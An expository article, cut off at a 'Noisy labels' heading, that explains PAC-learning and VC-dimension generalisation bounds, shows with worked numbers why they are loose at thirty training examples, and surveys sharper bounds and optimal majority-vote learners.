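# Generalisation guarantees from few examples: why PAC-learning bounds are loose and which bounds are tighter

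## What a PAC guarantee promises

A generalisation guarantee is an upper limit on how often a predictor learned from examples will be wrong on new examples. Learning theorists usually state these limits in a form called probably approximately correct, or PAC. With high probability over the draw of the training examples (the "probably"), the predictor has an error rate below a stated amount (the "approximately correct"). Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out the statistical core in 1971, and Leslie Valiant gave the framework its present form in 1984.

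PAC guarantees run into difficulty when data are scarce, which is common. Schindler and Ruz (2026) note in *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* that people who build text classifiers often have only 10 to 50 labelled examples per class. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients* (2026), classifiers that a language model wrote on top of a frozen text encoder reached an average test accuracy of 90% on eleven development datasets, with 16 labelled training examples per class and 16 more for tuning. Yet the standard bound in Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2026) can be uninformative even for a very simple model family, straight lines that divide the points of a plane into two classes. With thirty examples and no training errors, it limits the error rate only to 206%, although an error rate can never exceed 100%.

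The theory is too pessimistic, but models trained on few examples can still have high error. The same language-model-written classifiers averaged 64% on the datasets that the study had held out. In *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026), TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions on small tables of data, reached a balanced accuracy of about 70% at 32 shots, averaged over 28 two-class datasets on which guessing gives 50%. A user with 30 labelled examples and two classes therefore needs to know, with 95% confidence, whether their model's error is nearer to 10% or to 40%.

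### The terms

Suppose a user wants to sort messages into spam and legitimate mail. A predictor, also called a hypothesis, classifier or concept, is a rule that maps an input (here, a message) to a label. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source as the training data. Its training error is the fraction of the n training examples that it mislabels. The user can compute the training error exactly but can never observe the true error.

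Nearly every result in the subject assumes that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Without this assumption, the bounds do not apply. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter, where accuracy can drop sharply although both are in English.

Even under that assumption, training error is a poor guide to the true error of a predictor chosen for fitting the data. In an example from Seldin, a learner tries to tell from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. If the learner sees thirty draws from sixty students and may use any assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers, some assignment will match the sample perfectly. The learner can only guess for the other students, who make up at least half of the sixty, so its expected true error is at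 least 25% while its training error is zero. This happens because the learner chose from such a large set of predictors, called the hypothesis class. Any bound that uses the same examples to choose a predictor and to judge it has to account for the richness of that class.

The two standard settings are realizable learning, which assumes that some predictor in the class makes no errors, and agnostic learning, which does not. A method PAC-learns a class if, once the number of examples n is large enough, its true error is within ε of the best in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution the setting allows. The guarantee may therefore fail with probability up to δ, which is 0.05 in the thirty-example case. The sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices for a given ε and δ.

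### A bound for a finite class

Suppose the user writes down ten suspicious words before looking at any labelled mail. Each predictor uses a list of some of these words and calls a message spam if it contains at least one word on that list. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists and so 1,024 predictors. If one of them labels all thirty training messages correctly, how often could it still mislabel new messages?

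If a predictor chosen in advance has a true error above ε, it labels a random message correctly with probability below 1 − ε. Because the messages are drawn independently, it labels all n correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. A predictor that is wrong a fifth of the time has about a one in 800 chance of labelling thirty messages all correctly.

But the user did not pick the rule in advance. The user went looking for one that fitted, and with 1,024 candidates a one-in-800 accident is no longer remote. If all of them were wrong a fifth of the time, the expected number that fitted all thirty messages by luck would be about 1.3. The quantity to control is therefore the chance that any bad predictor in the class fits the data. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so for a class of M predictors this chance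 is at most M(1 − ε)^n. Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = 1 − (δ/M)^(1/n).

With M = 1,024, n = 30 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.28. With probability at least 95% over the draw of the thirty messages, every rule in the class that makes no training errors has a true error of at most about 28%. Textbooks often replace (1 − ε)^n by the slightly larger e^(−εn), which leads to the simpler formula ln(M/δ)/n but a looser bound, here 33%.

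If the user had fixed one rule beforehand and it had passed all thirty messages, M would be 1 and the bound 9.5%. Searching through 1,024 rules therefore adds almost 19 percentage points. The bound depends on M only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly: twenty candidate words, which make over a million rules, give 43%. With 26 words the bound passes 50%. It is then vacuous, meaning no better than what holds without data, because a coin toss already achieves 50% with two classes. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 has a smaller effect, raising the original bound only from 28% to 32%.

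The formula can also be solved for the sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach a given limit. Lowering the limit to 5% for the same 1,024 rules takes 194 examples.

The derivation relies only on the observation that the chosen rule made no training errors. It doesn't use realizability, the assumption that a perfect rule exists. That assumption matters when the user wants to know before collecting any data that some rule will fit.

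### Unequal shares of the failure probability

In the sum above, each of the 1,024 predictors received an equal share of δ. Nothing requires this. Give each predictor h a weight π(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and let the guarantee for h fail with probability at most π(h)δ. The total failure probability is still at most δ, and a predictor with no training errors now has the bound

ε(h) = 1 − (π(h)δ)^(1/n).

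Learning theorists call this the Occam's razor bound, since a natural choice is to put more weight on simpler predictors. Suppose the user suspects from experience that one word list will work, gives it half the weight, and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 1,023. If the favoured list fits all thirty messages, its bound is 11.6% instead of 28%. If a different list fits them all, its bound rises only slightly, to 29.8%.

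The weights must be fixed before anyone sees the examples. Otherwise the user could put all the weight on whichever rule happened to fit and claim 9.5% every time, even for the birthday rule. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) describes this as an exchange between a learner and a verifier. The learner sends the verifier the weights, the verifier draws the examples and passes them on, the learner picks a predictor, and the verifier computes the bound. Poorly chosen weights make the bound looser but still valid. The paper also cites a proof by John Langford that no bound computed from the training examples improves on this one without extra information, which strongly suggests that tighter guarantees have to come from such information.

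### When the training error is not zero

Real data are noisy, and often the best rule still makes a few mistakes. The agnostic version of the bound replaces (1 − ε)^n with Hoeffding's inequality, under which the training error of a fixed predictor falls more than t below its true error with probability at most e^(−2nt²). The same sum over the class then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every predictor in the class,

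true error ≤ training error + √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)).

For the 1,024 rules and thirty messages, the added term is 0.41, so a rule that gets three of the thirty messages wrong has an error bound of 51%, which is vacuous. Because of the square root, halving the added term takes four times as many examples. Reducing it to 5 percentage points takes 1,986 examples, about ten times the 194 that suffice when there are no training errors.

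Part of this is an artefact of the formula. Hoeffding's inequality treats every predictor as though its errors fluctuated as much as coin tosses do, and a predictor that is rarely wrong fluctuates much less. A sharper version measures the gap between an observed error rate q and a true one p by the binary kl,

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

In the form that Guan and colleagues give, Occam's bound limits kl(training error, true error) to ln(1/(π(h)δ))/n, which is ln(M/δ)/n for equal weights. The bound on the true error is the largest p for which kl(training error, p) stays within this limit. With no training errors it is 28%, the same as in the direct argument. With three errors in thirty it is about 48%, against 51% from the square-root version. The square-root version follows from this one because kl(q, p) ≥ 2(p − q)², and its only advantage is that it can be solved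 by hand. At thirty examples there is little reason to use it, though 48% is also a weak guarantee.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The word-list rules were a finite class, but there are infinitely many straight lines in a plane, and most models in use also form infinite classes. For these, ln M is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by counting the different labellings a class can produce on a finite sample instead of counting its rules, because the sample cannot distinguish two lines that label all its points identically. Thirty points can be labelled with two classes in about a billion ways, but by Sauer's lemma, straight lines can produce at most 4,526 of those labellings.

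The VC dimension, written d, is the standard measure of this richness. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, for at least one placement of the points. For lines in the plane d = 3. Put three points at the corners of a triangle, and for each of the eight possible labellings some line has all the points of one class on one side and all the points of the other on the other side. Four points fail wherever they are. If one lies inside the triangle of the other three, no line cuts it off from them. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. (Three points on a single line already fail, since no line separates the middle one from its neighbours.)

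Linear classifiers, which separate classes with a flat surface, have d = k + 1 in k dimensions. Schindler and Ruz represent each text as 768 numbers before classifying it, so a linear classifier on their representation has d = 769. Barring coincidences in the positions of the points, it can fit any labelling of thirty texts.

Finiteness of d settles the question of learnability in principle. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, a class of two-class predictors is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, in the realizable and the agnostic setting alike. How many examples are enough is a matter of rates, which Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. In the realizable setting, a method that minimises training error needs at most on the order of

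(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples, and no method can in general do with fewer than the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. Later learners that may step outside the class have closed the gap between the two. In the agnostic setting the order is

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

and here minimising training error is already as good as anything else, up to a constant factor. The pattern matches the finite class, with d in the place of ln M and the same jump from 1/ε to 1/ε² once the assumption of a perfect predictor goes. But "on the order of" conceals constants. These rates describe how the need for data grows, and by themselves they yield no number at n = 30; with the constants of a standard proof filled in, they lead to figures like the 206% for straight lines.

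### Three promises that are easy to confuse

A sample complexity is a guarantee about a learning method, made before there are any data. It has to hold for every distribution the setting allows, including the hardest, which makes it useful for planning but pessimistic about any particular task. In the agnostic setting, it limits only how much worse the method does than the best rule in the class. If that rule is wrong 40% of the time, a method that comes within 5 percentage points of it may still be wrong 45% of the time.

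An expected guarantee bounds the true error averaged over all the training samples the user might have drawn. For the 1,024 rules in the realizable setting, adding up the failure probabilities over all values of ε gives an average true error of at most 23%, lower than the 28% that holds with 95% confidence. The average can be low even if the error is high on some samples. For example, a method whose true error is 5% on nine samples out of ten and 50% on the tenth has an average of 9.5%, and a user who holds a single sample cannot tell whether it is the tenth. In *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, van der Laan (2026) derives a bound on the average from a high-probability bound by integrating over the failure probability. Converting in the other direction gives a much weaker bound. Without further knowledge, an average error of 2% implies only that the error is below 40%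 for 95% of samples.

A certificate is a number, computed from the data, that bounds the true error of the predictor the user chose, with probability at least 1 − δ. The finite-class bound provides one because it holds for all predictors in the class at once, including the one the user chose. Someone who has trained a model and must decide whether to rely on it needs a certificate.

The chosen predictor's true error is fixed, so a 28% bound on it is either right or wrong. The 95% applies to the procedure. If many users each drew their own thirty messages and followed the same steps, at most one in twenty would get a bound that was too low. That is a fraction of all users, including those who found no word list that fits all their messages. Suppose all 1,024 lists have a true error of 30%. At most 2.3% of users will then find a list that fits all their messages, so the guarantee holds, but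 every one of them who reports a 28% bound will be wrong.

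## Why the classical bound is loose at thirty examples

The classical bound for infinite classes rests on uniform convergence, which means that, with enough examples, the training error of every predictor in the class is close to its true error at the same time. It then doesn't matter how the user searched the class. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a theorem that Glivenko and Cantelli proved in 1933. The theorem implies, for example, that as a sample of people's heights grows, the proportion of the sample below each height approaches the true proportion for all of the infinitely many possible heights at once.

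Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended this to every class of finite VC dimension. Each step of their proof replaces some probability or count with a larger one that is easier to handle. With a million examples, these replacements add little to the bound on the error, but with thirty they leave no guarantee at all. Straight lines in the plane, which have VC dimension d = 3, are simple enough that we can calculate how much each step loosens the bound. The calculations below assume that a line has separated thirty training points without error and that δ = 0.05.

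### The ghost sample

Two lines that label the thirty training points identically may still differ elsewhere and have different true errors, so counting the labellings of the training points is not enough. The proof therefore uses a hypothetical second sample of thirty points from the same source, called a ghost sample.

Suppose some line fits the training points but has true error above ε. Its expected number of errors on the ghost sample is above 30ε, and with probability at least one half it makes at least 15ε errors there. (Chebyshev's inequality guarantees this once 30ε is at least 8.) So the probability that such a line exists is at most twice the probability that some line makes no errors on the training points and at least 15ε on the ghost points. The second event involves only sixty points, which lines can label in a finite number of ways.

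Next comes a shuffling argument. All sixty points come independently from one source, so the thirty that serve as training points are a random half. If a line mislabels ℓ of the sixty, the probability that all ℓ errors fall in the ghost half is at most 2^(−ℓ). Adding this up over the Π labellings that lines can produce on 2n points gives

probability of failure ≤ 2 · Π · 2^(−εn/2),

and setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

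ε = (2/n) log₂(2Π/δ).

The factor of 2 in front hardly matters, because it sits inside a logarithm. Settling for half the expected errors matters much more, because it doubles the final bound.

### Counting the labellings of sixty points

For lines, the exact value of Π is known. Thomas Cover counted the ways a flat surface can divide a set of points, and *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the count by adding one point at a time. In the plane, if no three points lie on a line, adding a point to p existing ones creates 2p new labellings. A single point has two labellings, so sixty points have 3,542.

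Most proofs do not use the exact count, because they have to work for any class with the same VC dimension. Sauer's lemma uses only d = 3 and allows up to 36,051 labellings. Textbooks often replace this bound with the simpler (2en/d)^d, which is about 160,700.

| Count used for Π | Labellings of 60 points | Bound on the true error at n = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| (2en/d)^d | about 160,700 | 151% |
| Sauer's lemma | 36,051 | 136% |
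| Exact count for lines | 3,542 | 114% |

The exact count is 45 times smaller than the one the usual formula gives, but using it lowers the bound by only 37 percentage points and leaves it above 100%. The 206% figure from Seldin's textbook is for a variant of the bound that also covers lines with training errors and allows for 216,001 labellings.

Thirty examples are enough to learn something about a line, although the table might suggest otherwise. To show this, we keep the exact count of labellings and replace the two approximations in the ghost-sample argument with exact probabilities. The proof may use any threshold for the number of ghost errors, and 19 works well. The probability that 19 errors among sixty points all fall in the ghost half is about 2.7 in 100 million, and summing this over 3,542 labellings gives about 1 in 10,600. A line with a true error of 36% makes 19 or more errors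 on thirty ghost points with a probability of about 1 in 470. Dividing the summed probability by this one gives 4.5%, which is within the allowed 5%. A line that fits all thirty points therefore has a true error of at most 36%, with 95% confidence.

So for lines, rounding in the proof accounts for most of the gap between 114% and a usable bound. But for flat surfaces in four dimensions the same calculation gives a bound just under 50%, and in five dimensions the bound is 50% or more.

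Others have tuned the ghost sample too. In *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs varied its size and the fraction of the expected errors that the proof requires it to contain, which cut the required number of examples by a factor of almost six when ε is small. In *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds*, Catoni gives an example with 1,000 training examples, d = 10, a training error of 20% and a 1% chance of failure. His bound on the error in the ghost sample is 51% with a ghost sample of 1,000 and 49% with one of 4,000. A more careful treatment of the variance lowers the bound to 45% with a ghost sample of only 1,000. That is still more than twice the training error, with over thirty times as many training examples as in the running case.

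### Overlapping failures

The classical bound adds up each labelling's probability of looking much more accurate on the sample than it is, as if no two labellings could do so on the same sample. But a line tilted slightly still mislabels almost the same points, so both lines look too accurate on mostly the same samples, and the sum counts those samples twice.

Lines through the origin show how much this can matter. Kontorovich and Larsen, in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026), assume that some line through the origin labels every point correctly. Any other such line is a rotation of it, and the two disagree on a pair of opposite wedges. As the rotation increases in one direction, each new pair of wedges contains the earlier ones. Consider the smallest rotation whose wedges hold at least a share ε of the data distribution. Every line beyond it also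 disagrees with the true line on those wedges, so it can fit the training points only if none of them landed there, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^n. Counting both directions, the probability that any line with error above ε fits the data is at most 2(1 − ε)^n.

At n = 30 this limits the true error to 12%. Lines through the origin can label sixty points in 120 ways, and the ghost-sample formula with Π = 120 gives a limit of 82%. Both bounds are valid for the same lines and data. The second is looser because it adds the probabilities of 120 overlapping events as if they were separate, when two events are enough.

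Lines that need not pass through the origin don't have this nested structure. Kontorovich and Larsen prove that for some distributions, with a fixed positive probability, some line fits the training sample perfectly but has a true error of the order of d ln(n/d)/n. A bound that holds for all lines and all distributions therefore can't avoid the logarithm that comes from counting labellings.

In the 1990s, Turmon and Fine tried to measure the overlap for neural networks in *Sample Size Requirements For Feedforward Neural Networks*. They treated the gap between training error and true error as a random function of the network's weights. When the gap is large for one setting of the weights, it tends to be large for similar settings too, so they estimated the number of regions where it is large. For a network with a single layer and inputs spread evenly over a cube, they estimated that about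 5.4d/ε examples are enough if there are no training errors. For d = 50 and an error of 10%, that is 2,700 examples, compared with about 13,900 from the VC formula they used for comparison. Their figure is an approximation for one input distribution, checked by simulation, so it cannot replace the guarantee.

### What the published formulas require

Most users would take the bound from a published formula. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, give an explicit one, which follows from a theorem that Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). The probability that some predictor in the class fits all n examples and still has a true error above ε is at most

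2 (13/ε)^(2d) e^(−εn/4).

For lines and ε = 50%, the factor in front of the exponential is 2 · 26⁶, or about 618 million. Bringing the bound down to 0.05 takes n = 8 ln(618 million/0.05), or 186 examples. For ε = 10%, the front factor is larger and the exponential falls five times more slowly, so the bound requires 1,316 examples. At thirty examples, even with ε = 100%, the formula gives an upper limit of 5,339 on the probability of failure, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

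Other versions of the same theorem need quite different numbers of examples for the same class and the same confidence:

| Bound for a line with no training errors | Examples for a 50% limit | Examples for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-size formula of Blumer and colleagues | 226 | 1,686 |
| Explicit form in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy | 186 | 1,316 |
| Formula of Shawe-Taylor and colleagues | 127 | 414 |
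| Ghost-sample steps with the exact count | 80 | 506 |
| One line fixed before seeing the data | 5 | 29 |

The first four rows all describe the same task of learning lines, so the figure of 1,686 examples reflects the proof used, not the amount of data that lines need. The last row shows how much the freedom to search adds to the number of examples these proofs require.

### Bound and measurement

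Even if every step in its proof were exact, the VC bound would still be loose for most tasks. It depends only on n, d, δ and the training error, so it must hold for the hardest distribution, and most tasks are easier than that.

David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro measured the effect in the early 1990s. In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* they trained networks with 50 inputs and no hidden units, which are linear classifiers, on two tasks. In the first, the inputs were zeros and ones, and the task was to determine whether most of them were ones. In the second, the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1, and the task was to determine whether their sum exceeded 25. They used training sets of 40 to 500 examples, trained twenty networks at each size, and tested each network on 2,048 new examples. They discarded the 4% to 8% of runs that did not converge.

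The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n with real-valued inputs, as the theory predicts for the worst case, but exponentially with inputs of zeros and ones. The network and its VC dimension were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the task. Networks with one hidden layer showed the same contrast on two harder tasks, with training sets of up to 1,000 examples.

All the measured curves lay below the theoretical bounds, and the real-valued curves were within a constant factor of them. Cohn and Tesauro conclude that worst-case bounds may be more relevant to typical performance than people had thought. That is a fair reading of how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but at a fixed sample size the constant matters. For these networks d = 51, and the sample-size formula of Blumer and colleagues needs 1,510 examples, three times the largest training set in the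 experiment, before it limits the error even to 100%. Turmon and Fine criticise the version that allows training errors on similar grounds. For d = 50 and a gap of 10 percentage points, its limit on the failure probability drops below 100% only at about 68,000 examples, which they say disagrees with practitioners' experience "by orders of magnitude".

Current models make the mismatch easier to see at small sizes. Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on many synthetic tables. They predict on a new table from the labelled rows the user supplies, without further training. *When Does Small Data Work?* (AlOtaibi, Eltahir and AlSubaie, 2026) tested one of them, TabPFN-3, with between 16 and 256 labelled rows from recordings of walking crowds. One task was to classify crowd density as low, medium or high from people's speed and direction, and the other was to tell apart counterflows,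 bottlenecks and corridors. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. A perfect score is 1. Each figure is a mean over twenty splits of the data that kept rows from the same time window together.

| Labelled rows | Macro-F1, density | Macro-F1, flow type | VC bound for a line in the plane with no training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
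| 16 | 0.588 | 0.555 | 191% |
| 64 | 0.648 | 0.671 | 60% |
| 256 | 0.665 | 0.719 | 18% |

The last column uses the ghost-sample steps with the exact count for a different and much simpler two-class problem, so only the shapes are comparable. The bound falls by a factor of ten over this range. At 16 rows, the model's density score is already 88% of its value at 256 rows, and its flow-type score is 77% of its value at 256. The model learned most of what it could from 256 labels after seeing only the first few, and the bound does not reflect this.

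The pattern continues at larger sizes. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the same model predicted loan defaults with an AUC of 0.700 on datasets of 750 observations and 0.763 on datasets of 30,000, where AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. Forty times as much data raised the AUC by only 0.063, so much of the remaining error probably comes from the task itself.

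On the eight largest of the twenty datasets in Frey (2026), *When, Where, How*, tabular models kept on average 80% of their full-data performance, corrected for chance, with 5% of the available rows labelled. But an algorithm chose which rows to label by how informative they looked, so the labelled rows are not independent draws from the source, and none of the bounds discussed so far applies to them.

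The study of small tables mentioned earlier is the closest match to thirty examples and two classes. At 32 examples, TabPFN's balanced error averaged about 30% across 28 datasets, while the textbook bound at that size is above 100% even for a line. The classical bound for TabPFN itself would be higher still, because a line is a far smaller class. However, the comparison is also unfair to the theory, because an average over 28 datasets is a weaker statement than a guarantee for each of them.

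### Large networks and random labels

The VC dimension d of a linear classifier equals its number of adjustable weights, so researchers often used the number of weights in place of d for neural networks too. When Cohn and Tesauro did this for their networks with a hidden layer, Blumer and colleagues' bound no longer fit on their graph.

People use a few dozen examples to train linear classifiers on text representations like Schindler and Ruz's, which has 768 numbers. For that representation, the explicit 1989 formula requires about 40,100 examples to limit the error to 50%. Counting weights in this way suggests that nobody should trust a model with more weights than training examples.

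Better constants will not close this gap. Flat surfaces in 768 dimensions can label sixty points in all 2^60 possible ways. The least likely outcome in the shuffling argument, a predictor that is right on all thirty training points and wrong on all thirty ghost points, has a probability of about 1 in 118 quadrillion. Multiplied by 2^60, that still comes to 9.7. A probability bound above 1 carries no information, however tight the other steps are.

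A simple experiment shows that the problem goes beyond the union bound. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on 50,000 photographs whose labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks learned to reproduce all or nearly all of these labels, but did no better than chance on new photographs. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training set and did well on new photographs.

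Any bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the number of examples and the training error is the same for the network trained on random labels and the one trained on true labels, because all three are the same for both. The network trained on random labels does no better than chance on new examples, so the bound cannot be lower than the error rate of random guessing.

The argument also holds exactly at thirty examples. Suppose fair coin tosses decide the labels of thirty texts. A linear classifier on 768 numbers can fit these labels, as it can any others, but its true error is 50% because coin tosses can't be predicted. A bound that holds for every distribution must hold for this one, so it must be at least 50% for every such classifier that fits its training data, including one that has learned a real pattern.

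Lines in the plane avoid this problem because they can rarely fit noise. They can produce at most 872 of the roughly one billion labellings of thirty points, so the probability that a line separates thirty points labelled by coin tosses is below one in a million. Separating the user's thirty points with a line is therefore strong evidence of a real pattern, while separating them with a classifier on 768 numbers is not evidence by itself. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues described the extreme case in 1989: if the class contains every function, then for any finite sample it contains one that fits the sample and is as inaccurate as one likes everywhere else.

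A useful bound has to depend on something that differs between the network that learned and the network that memorised, such as the trained weights, or a preference among predictors that the user fixed before seeing the data, as in the Occam's razor bound. The looseness of the classical bound does not mean that large models generalise badly or that no bound can work for them.

### Sharper uniform convergence

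Theorists have improved the classical bound in several ways since 1971. One improvement is to let the bound depend on the training error. In the form that Kontorovich and Larsen state, with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor h in the class satisfies

|true error − q| ≤ c [ √( q (d ln(e/q) + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ],

where q is the training error of h and c is an unspecified constant. If q is zero, the square root disappears and the gap shrinks like 1/n, apart from the logarithm, instead of like 1/√n.

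Catoni quotes an older version by Vapnik in which all the constants are explicit. For lines, with 1,000 examples, no training errors and the exact count of labellings, it limits the true error to 8%. The square-root bound that gave the 206% figure gives 46% at that size. At thirty examples, Vapnik's version gives 167%, or 187% if the line gets three of the thirty wrong. Both are above 100%, so neither limits the true error.

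Another improvement, called chaining, accounts for the overlap between failures. It covers the class with a few representative predictors, then with successively finer sets of them. The proof adds up failures over the differences between successive representatives instead of over all labellings. Those differences are small, so their random fluctuations are small too, and the bound no longer treats predictors that nearly agree as if they failed separately. For two-class predictors, chaining removes the logarithm from the classical rate, so on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to bring every training error within ε of the true one. No proof can improve on that order for all distributions.

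The October 2026 result of Alon, Hanneke and colleagues extends this rate to functions with real values, such as scores or predicted probabilities. It measures richness by the fat-shattering dimension, which resembles the VC dimension but counts a function as separating two labels only if its values clear a threshold by a margin that depends on a chosen scale γ. Without information about finer scales, no learner can in general guarantee an error below γ, so the goal is an error of γ + ε with as few examples as possible. Earlier proofs either reached γ + ε with extra logarithms in the sample size, or had the right sample size but an error of several times γ. The new proof reaches γ + ε without the extra logarithms, and a matching lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible in general.

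The theorem changes nothing for a user with thirty examples, because the rate for two-class predictors was already known and the theorem gives only the order of growth, not the constants. Even if the constant were 1, √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) for lines would be 0.45, so the bound would be 45 percentage points above the training error. The actual constant is much larger. One step of the proof multiplies a measure of the richness of the class by 32/√n, which is 5.8 at n = 30, to bound a quantity that can never exceed 1.

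## Learners with the best possible rate, and their constants

The classical bound applies to every line that fits the training data, so it has to allow for the worst of them. A learner that avoids the bad lines could do better, but thirty examples leave too much unseen for its error to fall below a certain level. Lower bounds describe this minimum error and hold for every learner. Since 2015, learning theorists have also found learners that reach it, up to a constant factor.

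### What no learner can avoid

Suppose a mail filter judges messages only by their sender. There are three senders, A, B and C, and the filter may block any of them, which makes eight rules and a VC dimension of 3. B writes 9% of the mail and A writes almost all the rest. The probability that thirty messages include none from B is 0.91^30, or about 5.9%. The learner's prediction for B is then the same whether or not B is a spammer, so in one of those two cases it is wrong on 9% of all mail. The same argument works if B's share is anything below 9.5%, because thirty messages then include none from B more than 5% of the time. No learner can therefore guarantee an error below 9.5% with 95% confidence. The bound for a single rule fixed in advance is also 9.5%.

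The lower bound on expected error also rises with d. Suppose each message has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of coming from each of d − 1 rare senders, and otherwise comes from one common sender. A sample of n messages misses any given rare sender with a probability of about 37%. If a coin toss decides whether each sender is a spammer, the learner mislabels on average half of the senders it missed, so its expected error is about (d − 1)/(2e(n + 1)), or 1.2% for three senders and thirty messages. At least one assignment of spammers must give an error at least as large as this average. The same argument works for every class of VC dimension d, because each has d inputs that it can label in every possible way.

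*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) quotes versions of both results with explicit constants. For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples and at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ). So no learner can guarantee an error of smaller order than (d + ln(1/δ))/n on every distribution.

For linear classifiers on 768 numbers, no proof can give a good worst-case guarantee from 30 examples. Take 769 equally likely texts that the class can label in every way. Thirty examples leave at least 739 of them unseen, so any learner's error, averaged over the possible labellings, is at least 48%, even though some classifier in the class labels every text correctly. For lines in the plane, the best possible error bound at 95% confidence is between 9.5% and the 36% given by the sharpened ghost-sample argument.

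### Fitting the data is not enough

The classical bound has an extra factor of ln(n/d) compared with the lower bound. This factor is necessary if the learner may pick any rule that fits the training data. Suppose eighteen senders write equal shares of the mail, none of them is a spammer, and a filter may block up to three of them, so d is again 3. After thirty legitimate messages, a learner can block up to three senders it has not yet seen without making a training error. On average, 3.2 of the eighteen senders have not yet appeared, and a learner that blocks as many of them as it can has an average true error of 14.6%. More generally, if there are somewhat more than n/ln(n/d) senders, about d of them have not appeared after n messages, and blocking those d gives an error of the order of d ln(n/d)/n.

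A sensible learner would block nobody here. But as Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) recount in *Majority-of-Three*, no learner that always outputs a member of the class can reach the best rate for every class. The learners that do reach it combine several rules into one that need not belong to the class.

### Majority votes

Simon (2015), in *An Almost Optimal PAC Algorithm*, came within a very slowly growing factor of the best possible rate by letting several predictors vote, each trained to fit a different part of the data. His argument bounds how often two predictors are both wrong. Suppose predictor G is wrong on 20% of inputs, and predictor H fits 100 examples that played no part in training G. About twenty of those examples fall where G is wrong. H labels all twenty correctly, so its error within that region is only of the order of d/20, apart from a logarithm. Both are therefore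 wrong on about 20% × d/20 = d/100 of all inputs. If G were wrong on 40% of inputs, about forty examples would fall in that region, and the result would be the same.

Hanneke removed the remaining factor with a recursive scheme for choosing the training subsets. From thirty examples, it makes nine subsets of 21. At every level of the recursion, each third of the subsets leaves out a block of examples that the other two thirds include, so the argument about G and H applies again. Larsen's *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* then proved the same rate for bagging, a standard method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging draws random resamples of the training set with replacement, fits a predictor to each and takes a majority vote. For thirty examples and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires at least 128 resamples.

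Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved in June 2026 that a majority vote of three predictors is enough. Their learner splits the data into three equal blocks and fits one predictor to each. The majority is wrong on an input only if at least two predictors are wrong. In the example with eighteen senders, suppose each predictor fits ten messages and blocks three unseen senders at random. Each predictor then has a 1/6 chance of wrongly blocking any given sender, and the chance that at least two do so is 7.4%. That is half the error of the single predictor trained on all thirty messages.

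The vote helps only if the predictors make errors on different inputs. Suppose each predictor blocks the first three senders, in alphabetical order, that it has not seen. The predictors then often block the same senders, and the vote's error is about 15%. The theorem covers this rule too, so the proof has to show that such overlaps become rare as n grows.

The version for the average error, which Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues proved in 2024, is easier to follow. They sort the inputs by how often a predictor trained on a random block gets them wrong. Two predictors trained on separate blocks are both wrong on an input with the square of that probability, so an input that a predictor gets wrong one time in a hundred contributes almost nothing. The inputs that predictors often get wrong cannot make up much of the data. If they did, each block would contain many of them, and a rule that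 fits many examples from a region cannot usually be wrong on half of it. Adding up the groups gives an average error of the order of d/n. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy apply the same idea to several new inputs at once and estimate the probability that all of them fall where both predictors are wrong.

### Noisy labels

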